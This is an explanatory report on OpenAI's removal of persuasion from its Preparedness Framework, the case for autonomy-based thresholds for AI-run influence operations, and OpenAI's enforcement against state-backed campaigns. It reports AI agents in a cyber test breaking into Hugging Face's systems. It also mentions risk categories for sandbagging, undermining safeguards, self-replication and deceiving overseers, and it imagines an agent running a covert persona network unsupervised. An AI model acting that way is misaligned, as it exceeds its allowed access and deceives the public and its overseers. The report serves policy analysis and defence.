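# Autonomy-based thresholds for AI influence operations after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

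## What are safety frameworks and influence operations?

An autonomy-based threshold for influence operations is a proposed rule under which an AI company would test how much of a covert propaganda campaign its model can carry out without human direction, and add safeguards once the model passed a stated level. The proposal responds to OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to remove persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks. The debate over it draws on two subjects that developed separately, the safety frameworks of AI companies and the online campaigns that governments, parties and hired firms run through fake accounts.

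### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers with such a document, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The documents go by different names but share elements such as the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and the developer must add new protections.

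This report concerns the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). For each category, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to severe harm, and sets two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it introduces a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In the biological and chemical category, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it can enable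 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has crossed a threshold. It can also order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by human experts. To learn what a determined abuser could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and the planned safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also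 needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

Astra, which OpenAI developed in 2026, is the first model the company has rated Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might meet that threshold for cybersecurity. It confirmed the finding two weeks later in *Path to Astra* (2026). A model meets the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

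Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that were not publicly known. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first.

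It is less clear how tightly such a document binds the company that wrote it. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. In the weeks before it confirmed the finding, the company paused some large training runs, mainly because agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

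### Usage policies

Usage policies are a developer's rules on what customers may do with its products. The developer enforces them by watching for violations and banning accounts. OpenAI forbids using its services for impersonation, political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, among other things. Its help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaign staff to use ChatGPT to prepare internal memos or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but prohibits anyone from using it to mass-produce campaign messages, automate outreach to voters or create fake comments.

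These rules are enforced after a model is released. In June 2026 OpenAI described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for covert campaigning. Before the ban, people behind one cluster had already used a publicly available model to generate comments and images blaming AI data centre construction for higher electricity prices.

A safety framework, by contrast, applies to the model, and at least on paper it can keep a model off the market. The two arrangements share some tools, since OpenAI counts user monitoring among the safeguards that can satisfy its framework, but the framework adds a test before release and a commitment to act on the result. A developer can also enforce a usage policy only against customers it can see. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can copy and run on their own machines, has no account for the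 developer to suspend.

### Influence operations and persona networks

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to shift what a population believes or does, often through fake identities. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a slightly narrower definition, limited to covert or deceptive efforts to influence opinions. Neither definition requires the message to be false or the operator to be a foreign power. In 2020, for example, Facebook suspended fake personas that were linked to Brazilian lawmakers and aimed at a Brazilian audience.

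Some operators aim to stir people who already agree with them into action, or to distract an audience, rather than to change minds. They distract by filling a discussion with rival theories or irrelevant material so that an unwelcome story gets less attention. Goldstein and colleagues point out that this can work even on readers who believe none of the material, so the quality of each message matters much less.

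Influence operations usually use a persona network, a set of fake online identities run together for one purpose. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation based in Saint Petersburg, posed as Black Americans and as conservative American activists, and sent direct messages to members of both communities. In 2020 the same organisation ran PeaceData, a sham news site. Its invented employees had computer-generated faces and job titles such as "deputy editor", and the operators maintained matching profiles for them on Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn. With this practice, which investigators call backstopping, a suspicious reader who looks up the editor finds her profiles on other sites too.

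### The stages of an operation

The PeaceData details come from *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023), which divides online operations into ten phases so that investigators can see where to interrupt them. The scheme also covers hacking and fraud, and it includes only what an outsider can observe or demonstrate, so it leaves out an operation's strategic goal. For influence operations alone, a simpler list of six stages that includes the goal is enough.

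Somebody has to decide what an influence operation is for and whom it should reach, which takes research. According to the US Department of Justice, the Internet Research Agency recorded the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments their posts drew.

To create identities, the operator needs email addresses, often phone numbers, and accounts, which it can open or buy. It then adds names, pictures and life stories to make the accounts look like they belong to real people.

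*Producing content.* This covers posts, comments, images and whole articles, in the language of the audience and preferably in its idiom.

*Posting and replying.* Operators vary widely in how hard they try to reach people. Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, put many videos on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook, often without even a hashtag to draw viewers. Nimmo and Hutchins call this approach "post and pray". Other operators buy advertisements, join political groups, reply to strangers or offer articles to real newspapers.

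*Coordinating accounts.* The personas have to push the same message at roughly the same time without appearing coordinated. Campaigners have organized this through encrypted chats, private training groups and, in Alabama in 2017, a spreadsheet that anyone could view.

Operators measure what gets a response and what gets removed, and adjust accordingly. They respell words to get past filters, and they replace lost accounts. After Twitter took down one Spamouflage persona, the operators acquired existing accounts, gave them the old name and picture, and announced, "This is my new account."

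Few operations go through these steps in a neat order, and some skip a step altogether.

Parts of the work were cheap well before language models. A Mexican operator showed on video in 2018 how he coordinated automated Twitter activity from a spreadsheet, and free websites supplied faces of people who did not exist. But operators still hired people to write and to answer strangers in character, day after day, in good colloquial English or Arabic. The Internet Research Agency started out by renting offices in 2013, and a successor operation acquired a building in Ghana in early 2020. Investigators have exposed "troll farms", offices of paid posters, in Albania and Nicaragua. PeaceData recruited a professional translator and freelance writers, who were native speakers and did not know whom they were working for.

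Offices and job advertisements are only indirect evidence of how staff spent their hours, but they fit the analysis of Goldstein and colleagues, who list the number of writers an actor can hire as one limit on a campaign. Operators who took the shortcut of pasting the same text into many accounts were easy to find, and a misused idiom could reveal that a writer was foreign. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to ease both problems, since a model can cheaply produce endless new wording. Planning and coordination presumably took fewer people than writing did, but an operation could hardly do without those people.

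By 2026 operators had brought models into several of these stages. *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes one of the two banned groups that OpenAI reported on in June of that year. The group used ChatGPT to write short comments, draw political cartoons, edit work reports and help design systems for monitoring social media. DiResta reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. In these cases the models helped with individual tasks. An AI agent, meaning a model that can operate a browser and other software over many steps towards a goal, might also carry the work from one task to the next. Some researchers use the term "AI swarm" to mean, roughly, a persona network that such agents run among themselves.

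### Persuasiveness and autonomy

A model can therefore contribute to an influence operation through its persuasiveness or its autonomy, and a developer setting a threshold has to decide which to measure. Persuasiveness is how strongly the model's output changes minds. A researcher can estimate it by showing a message to some people and not to others, then comparing their opinions. Autonomy is how much of the campaign the model can run without human direction, including how many stages it can handle, for how long, and how often a person has to step in. Either can be high while the other is low, as two invented cases show.

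A model can be highly persuasive and have almost no autonomy. Suppose a campaigner against a new dam asks a chatbot for a letter to local farmers, and in a trial the letter leads one reader in eight to change sides. The chatbot can only write, so the campaigner has to find the farmers, deliver the letters and deal with the replies. If she falls ill, the campaign stops.

Suppose an official in a port city gives an agent a one-sentence instruction to make it look as if residents support the new harbour fee. The agent opens 400 accounts for invented dockworkers and shopkeepers. For six weeks it posts, replies, replaces banned accounts and drops themes that nobody engages with. The official never checks on it. The posts are dull, and they don't improve any reader's opinion of the fee. The operation is highly autonomous and has almost no persuasive power, yet it may still mislead the city council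 about what residents want.

A persuasiveness threshold could catch the chatbot but would miss the agent, while an autonomy-based threshold would do the opposite. Persuasiveness and autonomy are somewhat related, because an agent that can measure responses and adjust may find better messages than it began with, but a high score on one is no evidence of a high score on the other.

OpenAI's framework already distinguishes between what a model might help someone do and what it "might be able to do on its own" in describing capability thresholds. The High threshold in biology concerns help to a novice, while both conditions for Critical in cybersecurity concern what the model can do with little or no guidance. An autonomy-based threshold for influence operations would therefore use wording that OpenAI uses elsewhere.

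It is harder to say whether an autonomy threshold would identify dangerous campaigns. Autonomy removes the need for staff, which was one reason campaigns stayed small. But a large campaign can still fail to reach anyone. Spamouflage had many accounts, yet its posts typically drew no engagement from outside the operation. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

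## Why did OpenAI stop tracking persuasion?

OpenAI said it stopped tracking persuasion because persuasion did not meet the criteria for severe risk that the company adopted in April 2025. It did not say which criterion persuasion failed. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories for nearly sixteen months, and a high enough rating could in principle have kept OpenAI from releasing a model.

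### The persuasion levels of 2023

The persuasion category first appeared in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI described the set as an attempt to find the fewest "tripwires" that would cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

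OpenAI graded models by comparing them with human persuaders because it defined persuasive capability by the kind of human persuasion a model could make cheap and widely available. Strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation with a campaigner or a polished podcast, but a model could produce persuasion up to its own level at almost no cost.

| Level | What the model's content can do | OpenAI's reason for the level |
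|---|---|---|
| Low | Persuade about as well as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact, so making them cheaper changes almost nothing |
| Medium | Persuade about as well as typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly assigned person | The model would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and ordinary scams, much as a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce would |
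| High | Persuade about as well as a "country-wide change agent" | The model could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes |
| Critical | Convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | The model would be a powerful weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

All four levels depend on how strongly the content affects the person who receives it, not on how many accounts the model can run, how long it can keep going or how often a human has to step in. The agent in the harbour-fee example would have rated Low because its posts didn't improve anyone's opinion of the fee.

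OpenAI did consider scale, as the comparison with a cheap workforce shows. But it assumed that every language model provides scale, because any model can write without limit, so only the quality of the writing was left to measure. The rating did not cover the other stages of a campaign.

Autonomy had its own category, and OpenAI's description of it would fit an influence operation quite well. OpenAI wrote that an autonomous model would let people carry out "scaled misuse" that adjusts to changing conditions and resists efforts to stop it. But the category's levels measured other things. A model reached Medium if it could chain actions together and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server or completing a job on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. It reached High if it could do open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself, and Critical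 if it could survive and copy itself in the wild, steal its own parameters, or do AI research with no human help.

An agent able to run hundreds of fake identities would probably have met only the description of Medium. OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories were likely to interact and that it had grouped the risks partly for convenience. It also called its definitions of Medium and higher levels speculative. It set no level for a model that combined ordinary persuasion with a great deal of autonomy.

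Only ratings above Medium had consequences. OpenAI planned to rate each model before and after adding safeguards such as refusals or restricted access. It could release a model only if the second rating was Medium or lower in every category, and could develop a model further only if that rating was High or lower. In a worked example in the beta, a newly trained model rates High for persuasion. The Safety Advisory Group accepts the evidence, and OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards bring the rating down to Medium. The company also tightens its security to keep foreign disinformation groups from stealing the model.

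### How OpenAI tested for persuasion

The beta contains a list of sample tests with blanks where the results would go. Two of them concern political beliefs. In one, people read articles on a political issue written by the model or by humans. In the other, they hold a long series of conversations with a "digital friend", which is either the model or a real person. Several more test whether the model's content leads people to donate to a charity, install a browser extension or enter their login details on a fraudulent site.

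OpenAI also counted deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as persuasion, so some of the sample tests would have checked whether a model could talk an OpenAI employee into running code with a hidden flaw or copying the model's parameters to a new location. Only the last item on the list concerned real campaigns. OpenAI would check what share of its users were using the models for political persuasion and whether any electoral campaign relied on them, though such usage data gives little indication of what a model could do.

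The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, a model that handled both text and speech. OpenAI registered its persuasion thresholds in advance and tested text and speech separately. For text, it measured how GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed participants' opinions on selected political topics, and compared them with articles by professional writers. Text "marginally crossed into medium risk".

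The voice experiment had more than 3,800 participants, all from US states where three election forecasters agreed that the Senate race was not close, presumably so that the study could not affect a tight contest. Participants either listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI measured how their hypothetical party preferences changed, then measured again a week later to see whether the change lasted. The model's clips were 78% as effective as the human clips, its conversations were 65% as effective as the human conversations, and OpenAI rated voice Low.

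These percentages compare one effect with another, so they do not measure how far anyone's opinion moved. The verbal definitions also give little help in interpreting them. A clip with 78% of a human's effect seems closer to "typical human-written content" than to a low-quality article, and the Low rating depended on numerical thresholds OpenAI had chosen beforehand.

Under the framework, OpenAI then published findings for o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. By April 2025 its recent models had reached Medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A Medium rating did not restrict a model's release. OpenAI later removed the Low and Medium levels from every category, saying they had had no operational role in its work.

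OpenAI would soon have had trouble using the persuasion category if it had kept it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 in a survey experiment with 6,157 people in early November 2025. The researchers left out a human comparison group, partly because earlier models had already outperformed human persuaders in their first study. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinions the most on both political issues tested, and Grok 4 the least. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was about one and a half times Grok's.

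Models that outperform human persuaders exceed the Medium level as worded, but it is unclear whether they have reached High, because OpenAI never defined a "country-wide change agent" or explained how an experiment on individual opinions could detect one. The beta had no level between the two, so a developer whose model was somewhat more persuasive than a person would have had to choose between Medium, which had no consequences, and High, which blocked the release.

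### The criteria of April 2025

Version 2 of the framework replaced the beta on 15 April 2025. Its definition of severe harm set the human toll at thousands of people, whereas the beta's definition of catastrophic risk had referred to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Both definitions used the same economic figure. The threshold therefore changed only a little, and OpenAI had included persuasion in a framework about catastrophes from the beginning.

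Under either definition, a manipulated election counts only if it leads to deaths or huge economic losses. But in the beta, OpenAI justified the High level for persuasion by its effect on elections and democratic outcomes. One could argue that persuasion therefore never belonged in the framework and that version 2 corrected an inconsistency, or equally that OpenAI had recognised a kind of catastrophe in 2023 that its definition missed, and should have changed the definition.

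Version 2 also introduced explicit criteria for choosing tracked categories, which OpenAI based in part on Meta's framework. A capability qualifies only if it creates a risk that meets all five:

- Plausible: it must be possible to identify a causal path by which frontier AI in this area leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
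- Severe: the area contains a plausible threat model that would end in severe harm, as the framework defines it.
- Net new: nobody could produce the outcome without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. The comparison takes in the scale, the cost and the type of actor.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure would remedy it.

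An experiment may measure a change of opinion precisely and still fail the "measurable" criterion if a change of that size is a poor guide to whether thousands of people will come to harm. An old kind of harm can count as "net new" if AI puts it within reach of a new type of actor or makes it far cheaper. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly and that a society has time to correct. Critics and defenders of the removal disagree about which of the five criteria influence operations meet, but a risk that fails any one of them is not tracked.

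A capability that fails can still become what OpenAI calls a Research Category. This is for areas that might cause or contribute to severe harm but need more study before OpenAI can measure them rigorously, and for abilities that could weaken the safeguards on a tracked category. OpenAI undertakes to develop threat models for these areas, to work on better tests and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI named five such categories:

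- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

### What OpenAI said about persuasion

OpenAI made persuasion neither a tracked category nor a Research Category, and explained this in a single paragraph that is mostly about other things the company does. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI said it would keep investigating misuse and studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on users' emotional well-being. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement from the same day, also mentions the restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying.

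OpenAI gives two reasons in the paragraph for removing persuasion. The first is its belief that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". It mentions its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. The second is that the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and OpenAI concludes that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion."

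The need for societal solutions cannot explain much of the decision by itself. It is not one of the five criteria, and OpenAI could have tracked persuasion while also supporting content-provenance laws. The same document combines tracking with public measures for other risks. If a model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI intends to halt development and contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. If one reaches High in cybersecurity, the company intends to contribute to better policies and tools for defence.

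OpenAI's reference to severe harm suggests that it thought persuasion failed the severity criterion, but the company did not go through its five criteria one by one or describe a threat model that it had considered and rejected. It explained its other changes in more detail. It separated AI self-improvement from the old autonomy category because the risk was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, which are three of the five criteria. It said that nuclear weapons require fissile material and classified expertise, and that the subject cannot be fully studied outside a classified setting. For long-range autonomy, it said the threat models were not yet mature enough.

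The missing detail matters because it determines what evidence could lead OpenAI to reconsider. If OpenAI dropped persuasion because nobody could describe a path to severe harm, a convincing description of one would reopen the question. If the problem was measurement, better tests might reopen it. If OpenAI thought that societies could undo the damage, the relevant evidence would be about how well they recover from manipulation. The published text best supports the first explanation but does not rule out the others.

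OpenAI may also have stopped tracking persuasion because it was hard to test quickly. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. An experiment that recruits thousands of people and contacts them again a week later is slower. OpenAI did not give this as a reason, so it is a guess.

It is harder to see why OpenAI did not at least make persuasion a Research Category. It had tracked nuclear and radiological risks in the beta, and it kept them in the framework as a Research Category when they failed the new criteria. OpenAI says it still studies persuasion, and Research Categories exist to organise such work. Outside the framework, though, OpenAI's research on persuasion carries no commitment to develop a threat model for severe harm and is not reviewed by the Safety Advisory Group.

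Version 2 also divided up the old autonomy category. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to realise a "High" threat model, such as a cyberattack. Only tracked categories have High thresholds, so once OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, there was no High threat model for an influence operation to realise. Read literally, the definition would not cover a model that ran a persona network for a year without supervision.

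OpenAI kept parts of the 2023 persuasion category under other headings. The definition of long-range autonomy includes successful social engineering "when needed", and deception appears under undermining safeguards. Under the framework, OpenAI therefore still has reason to study whether a model can trick an employee as part of a cyberattack, or mislead the people and systems that oversee it. The framework no longer tracks a model's effect on what a population believes or does.

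### Reactions in April 2025

Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the narrower scope in an interview with Axios. She said the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

Opinion outside OpenAI was divided. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected responses for Fortune the day after the release. Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy at RAND Europe, mostly described the change. He suggested that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory matter, or folding it into its existing rules on model development and use. He thought it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive capabilities were "still a contested issue".

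Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's hubris. She argued that the decision ignored context, because persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI or people in authoritarian states. OpenAI could accept much of this and still exclude persuasion, since harm to an individual falls far short of its definition of severe harm. Her objection makes more sense as a criticism of that definition.

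Oren Etzioni, who founded TrueMedia, a maker of tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the downgrade was a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The later experiments support his claim that models were becoming more persuasive, but they do not show that more persuasive models would cause harm on the scale the framework requires.

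Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. OpenAI's models had recently moved up to Medium on persuasion. But although it was unclear what High meant, they were probably still far from it, so there is little evidence that OpenAI removed the category to avoid having to hold back a model.

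The fullest defence Goldman and Kahn reported came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through the terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and was a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than a biological attack or a cyberattack. To illustrate the ambivalence, the article cites a finding by Cornell and MIT researchers that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A test of persuasive power would give high scores to both that chatbot and an effective propagandist.

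This is a good argument against a threshold based on persuasiveness, but a weaker one against a threshold based on autonomy, because running a covert network of fake people is much more specific than changing somebody's mind.

The decision to drop persuasion also had support from a severe critic of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, describes version 2 as an improvement on the beta but "totally inadequate", especially on the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. But in a footnote, the blogger wrote that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". The blogger was somewhat worried about models that manipulate and deceive, and less worried about their ability to change people's views, which OpenAI had focused on.

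Much of the other criticism in April 2025 was about safety testing and competition rather than persuasion. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus both warned of a race to the bottom. Marcus pointed to a clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Those who did discuss persuasion talked about how convincing models were, who was vulnerable and where the rules belonged. None of the remarks that Goldman and Kahn printed addressed how much of a campaign a model could run without people.

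### Later revisions

OpenAI returned to the subject on 28 May 2026 in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, next to cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The definition explicitly includes using a model for influence operations or election interference. The document also has a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, since it includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

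OpenAI created no threshold for influence operations. It set three risk tiers for each of the other three systemic risks but none for harmful manipulation, where it called its approach "exploratory". It said it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three but is still at an early stage with manipulation. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address many of these risks, including influence operations, than testing a model beforehand.

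This argument is clearer than the one OpenAI made in April 2025, because it concerns the point at which a developer can usefully intervene. But the novelty of the subject does not explain the missing tiers, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it describes most of them as exploratory too.

The new document did not change the Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document, it said the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

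The Preparedness Framework revision that OpenAI announced in August 2026 had causes unrelated to persuasion. According to Constantin, OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The changes OpenAI outlined on 18 August concern the monitoring, alignment and security of models during training as well as after release. The announcement does not mention persuasion or influence operations.

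In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it was still using that version's Critical threshold when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. No third version appears to have come out by early December 2026, and persuasion remains outside the framework.

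## How do OpenAI's usage policies deal with influence operations?

OpenAI prohibits influence operations in its usage policies, trains its models to refuse some requests to help with them, and employs investigators who find and ban the accounts behind them. None of these measures sets a level of ability at which OpenAI would have to withhold a model.

### The written rules

OpenAI trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets in the Model Spec, which in April 2025 included the rule against manipulating political views. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, which it set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The article adds that OpenAI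 wrote new default behaviours to support this value.

These principles are much broader than a rule about political manipulation. That rule probably survived the revision, perhaps in different words, since OpenAI reported retiring detailed style guidance, and Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

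The usage policies changed even less. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, rules out "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities", where demobilisation means discouraging people from voting. The same list covers deceit, spam and impersonation. The political clause is identical in a copy of the policies from November 2025. The changes OpenAI listed for the new version mostly concern the training of other models, the protection of minors, national security and high-stakes uses.

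One of those changes is relevant to autonomy. OpenAI used to prohibit customers from automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. It now prohibits automating high-stakes "actions", which include transactions and submissions. Its examples of sensitive areas include medicine, credit and migration, but not elections or public debate.

OpenAI's help page on campaigning is more specific, defining "political campaigning" as generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may not use ChatGPT to write individualised messages for distribution, even if staff check each one. It also may not ask a model which voters should receive which message, or deploy an agent that talks to voters. It may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, however persuasive the speech is. OpenAI's usage rules therefore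 already restrict campaigning based on scale and automation rather than persuasiveness.

The definition leaves out many influence operations. A covert campaign to discredit Ukraine, or to support the harbour fee in the earlier example, doesn't have to mention any candidate, party or ballot measure. Against such campaigns, OpenAI would have to rely on its rules against deceit, impersonation, lobbying or election interference. A persona network almost inherently breaks at least the rules against deceit and impersonation.

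OpenAI now says that its restrictions on campaigning give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* quotes an earlier reason, that OpenAI was still trying to understand how effective its tools might be for personalised persuasion. Mozilla's researchers found the ban easy to ignore. With an ordinary paid ChatGPT subscription, they generated personalised campaign advertisements for a US election in about five minutes. The experiment is old and reveals little about current models, but it illustrates why OpenAI needs to enforce its rules.

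### From signal to public report

OpenAI's models sometimes refuse requests from influence operators. In a Chinese operation that OpenAI reported in June 2026, the models refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on a political commentator named Li. But most of operators' requests look harmless.

Ben Nimmo, who co-wrote the ten-phase scheme for online operations, is now principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team. In a discussion that OpenAI (2026) posted in June, he compared an ordinary American who asks for a tweet supporting a candidate with someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who asks for nearly the same tweet and posts it from a fake American account. He said refusing all tweets about politics would be "overkill", so his team looks for deception in how people use the service.

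OpenAI's investigators look at what language a user writes prompts in, which time zone they work in, what subjects they focus on and what they tell the model about themselves. In the June case about data centres, the users wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese during Beijing office hours, and the posts then appeared on accounts that seemed to belong to Americans. OpenAI's AI agents do much of the searching. Nimmo said that a loosely defined search used to return about 99% false positives. Now agents can search for a rough pattern and discard most of the false positives. His colleague Albert Zhang leaves agents running overnight and may find five possible cases in the morning.

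*Investigation.* An investigator has to test the suspicion against a rival explanation, usually that the user is a real person commenting on their own country's politics for their own reasons. Colleagues check the evidence, and the investigator needs internal approval before acting. Some cases end at this stage because the user broke no rule.

Banning accounts does the most damage when an operation depends on a single AI provider. OpenAI reported one such case in October 2024. The operator had connected software directly to OpenAI's models and instructed them to adopt one personality after another and reply to tweets in character, for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. The ban took the whole operation offline for about ten weeks. Nimmo argued that an operation of this size also produces a very large signal, which would make a heavily automated persona network easier for the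 model's developer to find, at least while the network uses that developer's service.

OpenAI can close ChatGPT accounts but not Facebook accounts, so it shares information with Meta and other platform companies. In late 2024 it told Meta about a romance-scam centre in Cambodia. Meta removed far more accounts than OpenAI had reported, and sent back information that helped OpenAI find other centres.

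By June 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 61 operations of all kinds, including scams and hacking. Its public reports on influence operations usually include a rating on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. None of the first five influence operations that OpenAI exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

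### The operations disclosed in October 2026

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two groups of ChatGPT accounts it had banned. It named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work, including writing reports on their activities for an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

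People did most of the remaining work. The operators apparently used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to control a self-styled research platform called the Social Research Center. The centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators recruited local researchers, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, evidently without knowing that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these researchers' original work. The operators' own campaigns mostly attacked Ukraine's reputation, and some tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

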